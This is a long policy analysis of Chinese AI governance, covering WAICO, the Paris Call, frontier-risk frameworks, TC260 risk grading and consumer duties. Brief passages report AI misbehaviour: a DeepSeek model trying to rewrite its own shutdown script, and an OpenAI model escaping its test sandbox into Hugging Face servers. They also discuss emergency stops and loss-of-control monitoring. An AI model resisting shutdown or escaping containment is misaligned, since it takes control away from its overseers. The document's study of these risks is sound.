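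*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, published by the Central European think tank CEIAS, argues that WAICO treats safety as a matter of giving AI capabilities to countries that lack them. This can reduce risk. For example, training staff at a health ministry that has no AI specialists helps them tell whether a diagnostic system is making mistakes. But it does not make Chinese developers test their models for longer.

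CEIAS expects China to gain partners and reliable support for its positions at the UN, more than influence over the rules. It adds that abrupt changes in American policy, such as the restrictions on Anthropic's models, could make China seem the more predictable partner. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's diplomacy would win little support without its strong models, and open weights help because other countries can try those models for themselves.

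China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing Caixin, calls WAICO a push to shape governance outside the UN system, while China insists that the UN should remain the main channel. Both could be true, since members might use WAICO to agree on positions and then take them to the UN. A second organisation would also let China choose whichever forum suited it better on a given issue.

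### The white paper of October 2026

A white paper released in Beijing on 31 October shows more clearly how this cooperation works in practice. An AI school at Renmin University compiled it with a centre for AI cooperation among members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security and economic group. Another 24 institutions took part, including one attached to the government's main planning commission. According to Science and Technology Daily's *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance Released*, it calls for openness, controllable AI, inclusiveness and solidarity. Those are the headings of Xi's July speech, so the white paper is better evidence of official policy than of independent academic opinion.

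| Project | Partners or location | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AI and sensors for family farms | Brasilia, Brazil | Labour and material costs down 8–12%, maize and sugarcane yields up 6–10% |
| A related farming case | Apodi, Brazil | Efficiency up 80%, farmers' incomes up 60–80% |
| Eye scans for maternal health | Airdoc (a Beijing company), the Gates Foundation and local clinics | Pilot finished in Niger, early checks in Ghana, South Africa and Tanzania |
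| MAZU weather warnings | China Meteorological Administration | Adapted for seven countries, used by more than 40 through the cloud |
| Training for university teachers | The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peking University and an African Union body | Ten African countries so far, 52 planned |

These projects fit the idea of harmony well in one respect, because the partners adapt the technology to local conditions. Airdoc's system works offline, runs on cheaply modified cameras, and uses algorithms adjusted for African patients. An American foundation also takes part, which shows that rivalry between governments need not stop practical cooperation.

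The 60–80% income gain in Apodi is remarkable, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of it came from AI and how much from better machinery, prices or rain. More importantly for governance, nearly all the projects share benefits. The white paper proposes "security governance coordination" as one path for cooperation, but the main governance example is a legal AI model that Renmin University shares with other law schools. Sharing the model may help lawyers understand one another's systems, but it does not limit what developers can build.

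### China's answer on slowing down

In September 2026, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about calls by American technology leaders to slow AI development. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered on 15 September that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). He said that the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and keep the technology under control. He also cited version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before, and offered to work with all countries on a fair system of governance.

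Guo neither accepted a slowdown nor rejected one. This answer is partly persuasive, since a few American companies that paused alone would mostly be giving their lead to competitors, as in the two-company example above. But the same reasoning applies to China. If a slowdown works only when everyone joins, it would have been more useful for Guo to name the conditions under which Chinese developers would join, such as equal limits on training and inspections in both countries. Without such conditions, an appeal to "true multilateralism" lets each country wait for the others.

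China has good reasons to be wary of a pause. Its developers are behind the American leaders and short of advanced chips, so an equal pause could preserve the American lead. In the July speech, Xi had also opposed countries stretching the idea of national security to put their own security above that of others, which many listeners would take as a reference to American chip controls. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether those controls would end during a pause.

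### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the French-led Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

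| | WAICO | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who joined | 38 governments by November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies |
| Main purpose | Access to AI, training and joint governance | Testing and warnings about incidents |
| Specific promises about safety | None in the ministry's summary | Outside tests "where appropriate" and shared alerts |
| Notable absentees | The United States and EU members | China, the United States, Google and Meta |

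The Paris Call's advantage is that some of its signatories build the most powerful models and could change them immediately. Its weakness is the phrase "where appropriate", which lets a company avoid a test by deciding that the test is inappropriate. WAICO represents far more governments, many of which have had little say in how AI develops. Neither arrangement gets the American and Chinese governments to accept the same obligation, which they would have to do to prevent a race between them.

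### Where Chinese and American documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics on which such obligations might be possible. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and extracted 430 passages about the risks of AI or ways of governing it. Two researchers independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, then settled their own disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

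| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, unexplainable models, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on chips and data, liability, pilot schemes |

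The two countries agree more about AI's risks than about how to reduce them. On governance, they agree most on measures that impose little burden, such as consulting more people. They agree little on liability and on limits to chips and data, which can heavily burden companies or rival countries. Licensing and audits don't fully fit this pattern, since they can also be expensive but drew moderate agreement.

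Chinese and American approaches can use the same term for different practices. American companies promised independent security testing partly because outsiders may find problems that insiders miss, whereas Alibaba recommended a neutral third party only for providers that could not do the evaluation themselves. Both countries tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but a Chinese benchmark classified this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American officials asked whether AI would make a weapon easier to build than it already is with the internet.

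International cooperation was among the most doubtful cases of overlap. The Biden administration wrote that it would seek partnerships with other countries, and China's internet regulator wrote of exchanges in an "equal and mutually beneficial way", but these statements were so broad that Siddiqui and colleagues could not tell whether they overlapped at all. International cooperation was also the least common type of proposal from Chinese academics in Zhu's count.

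The study leaves out international declarations and focuses on what each country told its own people, which makes the agreement more believable. But the comparison is lopsided, because nearly half the Chinese passages come from companies, while 161 of the 189 American ones come from the federal executive, many of them from an order that Trump has since rescinded. Some Chinese positions have also changed. In 2024 a standards committee deleted a reference to chemical and biological weapons from a draft, but its 2025 Framework recommended keeping sensitive weapons material out of training data. Somebody should repeat the study with documents from 2026.

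### Whether cooperation restrains anyone

The clearest restraint between China and the United States is Xi and Biden's agreement to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. It probably changed little, because neither government likely wanted to hand those decisions to a machine, and there is no public system for checking compliance.

Other joint commitments are looser. China and the United States both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI's risks, and China co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on AI in 2024. China then did not join a government statement at that year's Seoul summit, although the Chinese developer Zhipu joined the companies' pledges. In unofficial talks that do not bind their governments, scientists from both countries have gone further, agreeing on "red lines" such as AI that copies itself autonomously or deceives regulators.

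Siddiqui and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. They recommend starting with a similarly narrow subject, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or keeping stolen model weights away from terrorists and criminals. This seems the most promising route because it requires little trust. Each country is safer when the other guards its weights well, even if they remain rivals in everything else.

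To show that an agreement restrains a government or company, researchers would need a case in which one gave something up because of it. For the Paris Call, they could count the incident alerts signatories share and the releases they delay after an outside test. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Google and Meta would help, if researchers allowed for differences that existed before November 2026. A year without alerts would be a bad sign, given how many incidents companies disclosed in 2026.

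WAICO could start by publishing its voting rules and its members' contributions. Researchers could test CEIAS's prediction by comparing how members and similar non-members vote on AI at the UN before and after WAICO begins work. If members move towards China's positions without changing any domestic rules, WAICO will have built a bloc. The UN holds few votes on AI each year, so a reliable answer would take several years.

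A quicker test would come if a WAICO member found a serious fault in a Chinese model and published its findings. If the developer fixed the fault and the member kept its training places, China would have shown that its idea of harmony allows criticism.

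## Long-term planning in governance

Long-term planning has two meanings in Chinese AI policy. In the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, it means preparing for the risks of AI far more capable than today's, while China's national plans set targets for the growth of the industry years ahead. A country can plan its industry's growth very well and still be unprepared for an AI system that its operators cannot stop.

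### Preparing for risk and planning for growth

The Beijing principle calls for research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and for "strategic designs" that keep AI beneficial. AGI usually means AI that can do everything a person can, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses people in every respect. The principle does not specify who should pay for the research, or what anyone should do if it showed that a system was too dangerous to build.

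The 2017 national plan is much more specific about growth. It set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, the year by which China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The current five-year plan also runs to 2030. In August 2025 the State Council launched the "AI+" initiative to spread AI throughout society.

The two kinds of planning can help each other. The 2017 plan also called for China to have a first set of AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's safety, by 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, argues in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025) that AI development needs safety at its core if growth is to last. That is plausible where safety work prevents failures that would frighten customers or provoke a ban. Safety research may also need many years of steady funding before its results are usable, and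 a state that plans in five-year periods can provide that.

Development and safety goals compete when caution causes delay. If a state-backed laboratory six months from a national target found that its new model could copy itself to other computers, the Beijing principle would give it a reason to stop and study the model. But stopping would make its managers miss their deadline, and they might lose their budget to a rival. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's aim of using AI as a source of national strength seriously constrains individual companies and scientists. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both practice and rhetoric.

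### Chinese views of extreme risk

Several prominent Chinese scientists think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. Fang Binxing, who directs a network security laboratory in Guangzhou, wrote in 2020 that AI systems willing to harm people to protect themselves would bring disaster. Computer scientists at Peking University argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Zeng Yi fears that a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants, and asks why it should be kind to us if we are not kind to other forms of life.

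Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, so their collection cannot show how common these views are. But some people who hold them are influential. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng warned that self-improving AI could escape human control. Xue Lan, who chairs the national committee on AI governance, signed a 2024 statement urging governments to prepare for AI emergencies.

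Xi Jinping used the phrase "loss of control" (失控) about AI in a speech in July 2026, apparently for the first time in public. Safety researchers use the phrase for AI that pursues goals its developers never intended, but DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that China's leaders may mean something different. Sheehan and Singer note that if AI escaped human control, the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of it too.

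Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, proposes planning for an AI version of the Chernobyl accident. Weng argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* that existing work deals with how an accident unfolds and what it does, but neglects who causes it and how it affects later generations. Weng's remedies include safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and backup systems. An advantage of this approach is that people can agree on a worst case without agreeing on how likely it is.

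Chinese doubters mostly question how soon the danger will arrive or how much priority it deserves. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank (apparently CAICT) accepts that AGI could escape control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. That ranking makes sense only if preparation is quick, because a danger ten years away is already urgent if reliable methods of control take ten years to develop.

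Zhu Songchun, a leading AI researcher, says China should explore several routes to general AI, including models of human cognition and learning from "small data", instead of simply following American large language models (interview summarised by Yuan, 2025, in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*). His argument is about strategy and does not deny the risk. But it matters for planning, because rules that identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them, as the EU's partly do, could miss a general AI that learned from little data.

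Students seem less worried. In *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI*, respondents ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. They still strongly supported regulation, and 60.7% believed AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

### The survey on strong AI

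*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the most detailed Chinese survey on the subject. It uses "strong AI" to cover both AGI and superintelligence. The survey asked 13 questions online between 18 May and 14 July 2021 and received 1,032 valid responses. About 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% had other occupations. Sixty-three respondents held honours from Chinese AI or computing bodies.

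| Question | Yes, all respondents | Yes, respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Can strong AI be achieved? | Over 76% of AI specialists, with other groups similar | 81% |
| Should people develop it? | 77% | 79% |
| Does it pose an existential risk to humans? | 68% | 72% |
| Can it coexist harmoniously with humans? | 69% | 69% |
| Are humans willing to coexist harmoniously with it? | 69% | 76% |

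If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of respondents thought that strong AI threatens human existence and that people should develop it anyway. Many expected large benefits, above all higher productivity. The question about existential risk also had no scale for likelihood, so respondents who put the chance at one in a thousand and those who put it at one in two would both have said yes.

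Some of those who thought strong AI was impossible said that machines cannot have consciousness or emotions, or that the human brain is too complex to reproduce. Others cited risk and ethics, which bear more on whether strong AI should be built than on whether it can be.

The most common answer on the timing of strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun report that about 90% of respondents chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. That figure includes everyone who chose any date, so it shows only that about one in ten did not expect strong AI to arrive. It does not support Zeng and Sun's conclusion that Chinese respondents expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts do. Among respondents with honours, 5% thought autonomous AI could reach the human level by 2030, while 21% thought it would get no further than the level of a fruit fly. All respondents answered more than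 a year before ChatGPT came out, so their dates are a poor guide to Chinese opinion now.

The researchers shared the questionnaire partly through their own WeChat contacts, so the sample does not represent the Chinese public. Some groups were also small. Support for developing strong AI was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%, but with only 55 of them, the margin of error is about 13 points, almost as large as the gap between their support and the average.

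In April 2023 Zeng's two research centres surveyed 566 people about the open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models (*Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*, International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023). Henshall (2023) reports that 91% of respondents, apparently in the same survey, supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks for AI models. Together with the 2021 results, this suggests that many educated Chinese people want both advanced AI and rules for it.

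### What Framework 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, already mentioned extreme risks. According to Geopolitechs, it covered access to knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons and, as an extreme scenario, AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. Version 2.0 has more guidance on what to do about such risks. Version 3.0 has since replaced it, but TC260's work on grading grew out of version 2.0.

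A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of control. It calls for a system of human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", which would let people immediately halt a system or take it over. It also recommends being able to restore an earlier version.

An emergency stop works only on the copies an operator controls, and only if the system does not interfere with it. In tests, a DeepSeek model sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. The switch is therefore safer where the AI cannot reach it, such as on the power supply or a separate computer.

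The drafters warn that terrorists could obtain dangerous knowledge about weapons through AI systems that look up documents while answering. They advise keeping weapons material out of training data, but this only partly addresses the danger, because these systems can find material they were never trained on. Developers would also have to filter what the systems retrieve.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. Hong also told China Daily that the update brings China closer to international norms, so some of the new language may be meant for foreign readers. Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is domestic, because version 1.0 led to Chinese technical standards within months.

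### Grading one system

Version 2.0 grades a risk by how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. SESEC lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

TC260 has drafted two documents that would make the grades usable. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes one of them, a draft national standard released on 15 July 2026. Assessors would consider the likelihood and severity of each harm, and the strictest applicable level would decide the overall grade. (China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, but the year may be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the release.) The other document, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, is a draft guide from January 2026 on what organisations should do once they have a grade.

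Take an invented example, an AI agent that controls the pumps and the chlorine at a waterworks.

| Factor | The waterworks agent | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Controls the treatment of drinking water | A wrong dose could injure people |
| Level of intelligence | Plans its own actions and operates other software | Staff may not foresee what it will do |
| Scale | Serves two million people | One fault could affect a whole city |

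An assessor might rate an agent's ethical risk low, its risk to computer systems considerable and its physical risk major. The agent's overall grade is the highest of the three ratings, in this case major, the fourth of five levels.

Under the draft guide, every organisation that builds or runs the agent would need a safety capability rating at least as high as the agent's grade. A contractor at level three would have to improve or be replaced. The waterworks would have to name the person with primary responsibility and plan for one-click takeover, a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. It would test the agent every year. It would also have to retest the safeguards if it later served five million people or gave the agent a much more capable model, and return to the planning stage if they failed.

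If the system only recommended doses to an engineer, an assessor might lower the physical risk grade to "considerable". This gives the waterworks a good reason to keep a person in charge, but also a reason to exaggerate how carefully the engineer checks the recommendations. Developers and operators would grade their own systems, and China Briefing already advises companies to design products around a target grade.

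The larger gap is that TC260's scheme grades applications. A general model that could help someone create a dangerous virus has no single purpose and no fixed number of users before release. Regulators who want to catch that risk early need thresholds for the model itself.

### What Chinese developers publish

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI proposed risk thresholds for AI models in July 2025. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. Developers would predict a model's abilities before building it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. A model close to a yellow line would get stronger protection and more oversight. If it crossed a red line, the developer could restrict its release or further development.

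One red line for biology is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework tests for this with two sets of questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Such questions measure what a model knows better than whether it could guide a novice through an attack, so a high score should lead to further tests.

The two organisations intended the framework as an example for other developers, but Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. Companies have promised more. Seventeen, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.AI promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, published in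 June 2026.

The count of three in thirteen predates DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026. DeepSeek had reportedly tested earlier models for self-replication and hacking skills without disclosing the results.

Outsiders have filled some of the gap. Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors the risks of leading models. According to its *AI Safety in China*, the platform's May 2026 data showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, the platform's risk indices rose severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. These results are a reason not to give loss of control a low priority. But Concordia AI also helped write the thresholds in the Shanghai framework and has carried out a model test commissioned by DeepSeek, so China would benefit from more than one organisation of this kind.

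State-backed testers tell the public less. In July 2025 CAICT released results for the coding abilities of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT anonymised most of its results, so companies choosing a model will find it hard to avoid the two high-risk ones.

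CAICT's general safety benchmark has also changed focus twice. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the first version, in April 2024, tested for an "appeal for power", but an update a year later reported only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The February 2026 version covers frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

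Red lines may yet be included in national standards. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new TC260 working group on AI safety. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

### AI in emergency planning

China has made more visible progress in preparing for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi called for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidance for generative AI providers that sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidance follows the four phases in China's emergency law, which are prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

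These arrangements had an early test in 2026, when Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, but this danger was fairly ordinary. It would be much harder to deal with a system that had copied itself to computers abroad, where Chinese officials could not switch it off.

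Zhang and colleagues put prevention first, comparing it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They want developers to commit in advance to tests and safeguards through frontier safety policies. The new AI article in China's amended Cybersecurity Law does not require such policies. It mainly commits the state to supporting AI and improving oversight, and it creates no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

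### American and European frameworks

Western developers publish more about their plans for extreme risks, and some laws now require it. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Even so, eight of the twenty companies that promised frameworks at Seoul, including the three Chinese ones, had not delivered. Zhang and colleagues describe three sets of rules:

| Rules | What large developers need | When they must report serious incidents | Legal force |
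|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A framework with tiers of risk, at least one of them beyond current models | Two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches | A voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that the developer must follow | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Penalties up to $1 million, in force since January 2026 |
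| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Penalties up to $3 million for repeat violations, from January 2027 |

The content of these frameworks is becoming more similar across countries. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document from the American evaluation group METR, covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's policy uses nearly the same four categories.

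Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold defined in the company's policy, so it launched the model in May 2025 with stronger protection of the model's weights and stronger safeguards against misuse.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, since competitors might carry on. METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without reaching a point that forces a decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

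Anthropic's change also shows the limits of California's law. A developer has to follow its framework, but it writes the framework itself and can weaken a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. A fine of $1 million would mean little to a company that spends billions on computing.

The US government has held back models too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026, after forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the administration was still debating how to release them. It also found confusion across the industry about how to measure AI risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and that China has a similar problem. Holding back a model without a published threshold shows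 that a government has power over developers, but not that anyone had planned for the risk.

### Signs that a plan binds anyone

A plan binds a developer if it makes the developer do something it would otherwise have avoided. The clearest evidence would be if a company set a threshold, published a test showing that its model had crossed it, and then delayed or cancelled the release while competitors went ahead with theirs.

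Recent cases provide only parts of this. Anthropic applied its threshold in 2025, but the result was stronger protection, not a delay. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for such a delay. But the delay was short, and Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model afterwards. DeepSeek has published tiers with consequences, but they are only days old.

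Researchers could start collecting better evidence now by saving a dated copy of every published framework, Chinese and Western, and following each company's major releases for two years. For each release, they would record whether the company ran the tests it had promised, published the results and took the measures it had specified. They should also check whether the company had changed the relevant threshold shortly before the release, because a threshold does not constrain a company that moves it whenever a model approaches it.

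Governments should be judged by a different test because they also fund and promote the industry. In 2023 a group of Chinese and Western scientists called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund independent safety research in at least the same proportion. If China published the share of its state-funded AI research that goes to safety, outsiders could see how much of its long-term planning is about risk. China could also make some targets in the next five-year plan conditional on safety tests. If officials then postponed a target because a model had failed, they would be putting preparation for risk ahead of growth.

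## How much care can be asked of consumers

Most risk thresholds and ethics reviews apply before an AI system reaches the public. Other harms can arise when people use it, such as when someone pastes a bank card number into a chatbot or stops seeing friends because a companion app is easier company. Users can prevent some of these harms by taking care, and it is fair to ask them to. But Chinese officials also ask consumers to do things that only an expert could do, although China's binding rules place most duties on providers.

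### The case for careful use

Some harms arise only in use because the user knows things the developer does not. A chatbot's advice about a painkiller may be sound in general but dangerous for a man who takes another drug and did not mention it. The developer can make the chatbot ask about other drugs but cannot make him answer correctly. Users also decide what to do with the output, such as whether to send a fake video of a colleague to the whole office.

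Yan Hongxiu and Yang Yingyu (2024), in *生成式人工智能时代的使用者伦理研究*, argue that research on the ethics of generative AI has concentrated on companies and states and neglected users, who shape and spread the technology as well as benefiting from it. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) make a legal case in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*. They start from freedom of use and add duties according to who the user is:

- Users in general should label AI-generated content and check the results.
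- People who use AI in a commercial service, or to process personal information, should also disclose this and explain it.
- Professional users who could cause serious harm should manage the risks, control the quality of the data they put in, and maintain the system.

This is fairer than the 2021 Ethical Norms, in which the same articles cover a city government and a teenager.

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* set the same standard for all users. Under "Use Wisely and Properly", they should have "the necessary knowledge and ability" to run a system as its designers intended. That is reasonable for a radiologist but a lot to ask of someone who has just downloaded a free app. The other two principles for use, on informed consent and on education, make the demand more reasonable because they require others to provide the information and training first. It is hard to blame users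 for not knowing how to use a system if nobody has informed or trained them.

### What officials tell users to do

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), the non-binding first version, has six instructions for general users:

1. Be aware of the risks and choose products from reputable providers.
2. Read the contract or terms of service, understand the product's functions, limits and privacy policy, and have reasonable expectations of its judgement.
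3. Avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily.
4. Know how the product processes data, and avoid products that do not follow privacy principles.
5. Watch for cybersecurity risks, so as not to become a target of attacks.
6. Consider the effects on minors, and prevent addiction and excessive use.

The same document requires providers to explain a product's uses and limits in a user-friendly way, to support "informed choices and cautious use". Providers must also use consent forms and service agreements to help users take on "responsibilities of supervision and control". However, a company could use the agreement mainly to shift blame to customers who never read it.

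On 19 May 2026, TC260 released its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing, the drafters included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. The guidelines advise users to use AI in moderation, to treat it as "a tool to assist real life", and not to let it replace real relationships and activities.

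TC260 also issued an official interpretation, available in English as SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). It summarises the duties of each group:

| Group | Duties in the official interpretation |
|---|---|
| Application developers | Look beyond performance metrics, exercise extreme caution, keep systems transparent, controllable and traceable |
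| Service providers | Guarantee a right to opt out, collect as little data as possible, set up emergency intervention |
| Users | Use applications rationally, obey the law, protect themselves, fulfil their obligations |

The users' duties are the vaguest. Users cannot check whether they are using AI "rationally" as easily as a provider can check whether its app has an opt-out button. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) says that the guideline creates no new rules and that its drafters ranked national interest and social order above individual well-being.

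More practical advice followed in a separate guide for users. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guide* (2026) summarises the January draft, which advises users to check whether a company may train its models on their data, look closely at requests for access to their devices, verify answers, and report problematic content. It also tells them not to flood a service with requests or generate unethical material. TC260 released the final guide on 24 August. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* reports that the final guide also advises people to get AI services through legitimate channels.

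### Which instructions an ordinary person can follow

| Instruction | Can an ordinary person follow it? |
|---|---|
| Keep sensitive information out of chats | Yes, in most cases |
| Choose a reputable provider | Roughly, by picking a well-known one |
| Report problematic content | Yes, if the app has a simple way to do it |
| Use AI in moderation | Most people can, but those who are already dependent may not be able to |
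| Prevent children's overuse | Partly, since parents cannot watch every device |
| Verify answers | Easy for a train time, hard for a diagnosis |
| Read and understand the terms | Possible but slow, and some terms need a lawyer |
| Avoid products that break privacy principles | No, because the data processing happens on the company's servers |
| Avoid becoming a target of cyberattacks | Partly, since users cannot find flaws in the product |

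TC260 did not sort its instructions by difficulty. The 2024 Framework includes strong passwords and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) only in its list for government departments, critical infrastructure and similar users. Almost anyone can turn on multi-factor authentication, and it would protect a consumer better than a general reminder to be "mindful of cybersecurity risks".

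A rating could replace some of the expertise. In June 2026 Xinhua's website and the think tank CAICT published a guide that grades the security of AI assistants from L1 (basic) to L5, so that companies, governments and individual users can choose one suited to the risk. According to Xinhua's report on the guide, assessors would review documents, check settings and try to break in. Consumers could do none of this at home. Such ratings could help a great deal if independent bodies awarded them. But the guide stresses the value of an authoritative knowledge base, and the report recommends Xinhua's own, so one of the lead authors has a commercial interest in the advice.

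### Warnings about agents

AI agents make careful use both more important and harder. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, while an agent can delete files or send money on its own. TC260's Framework 3.0 notes in its preface that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that personal assistants and phones with built-in agents are spreading to the general public.

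On 5 August 2026 China's Ministry of State Security published a safety guide for every AI user. It followed an incident in July, when an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity test broke out of its isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, the ministry advised users not to:

- use foreign AI tools of unknown origin carelessly
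- enter identity card numbers, bank card numbers or home addresses carelessly
- give an AI tool every permission on a device
- believe or spread unverified AI-generated claims
- put classified or internal documents into any online AI tool

An ordinary person can follow nearly all of this advice, but none of it would have prevented the incident, which happened during a developer's own test after the testers had switched off some of the safeguards. The ministry also told users to rely on official sources for national policy, current social issues and public safety. That helps against invented news, but it also suits a government that wants to control the discussion.

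Detailed advice on agents is much more technical. AIIA (2026), a Chinese AI industry alliance, wrote a guide to OpenClaw and similar agents for individuals as well as companies. It covers deployment, use and removal. Its three principles are trustworthy operation, controllable permissions and traceable risks. TC260 published its own guideline for individuals and organisations on 1 July. According to USITO, it covers the stages from assessing an agent to decommissioning it.

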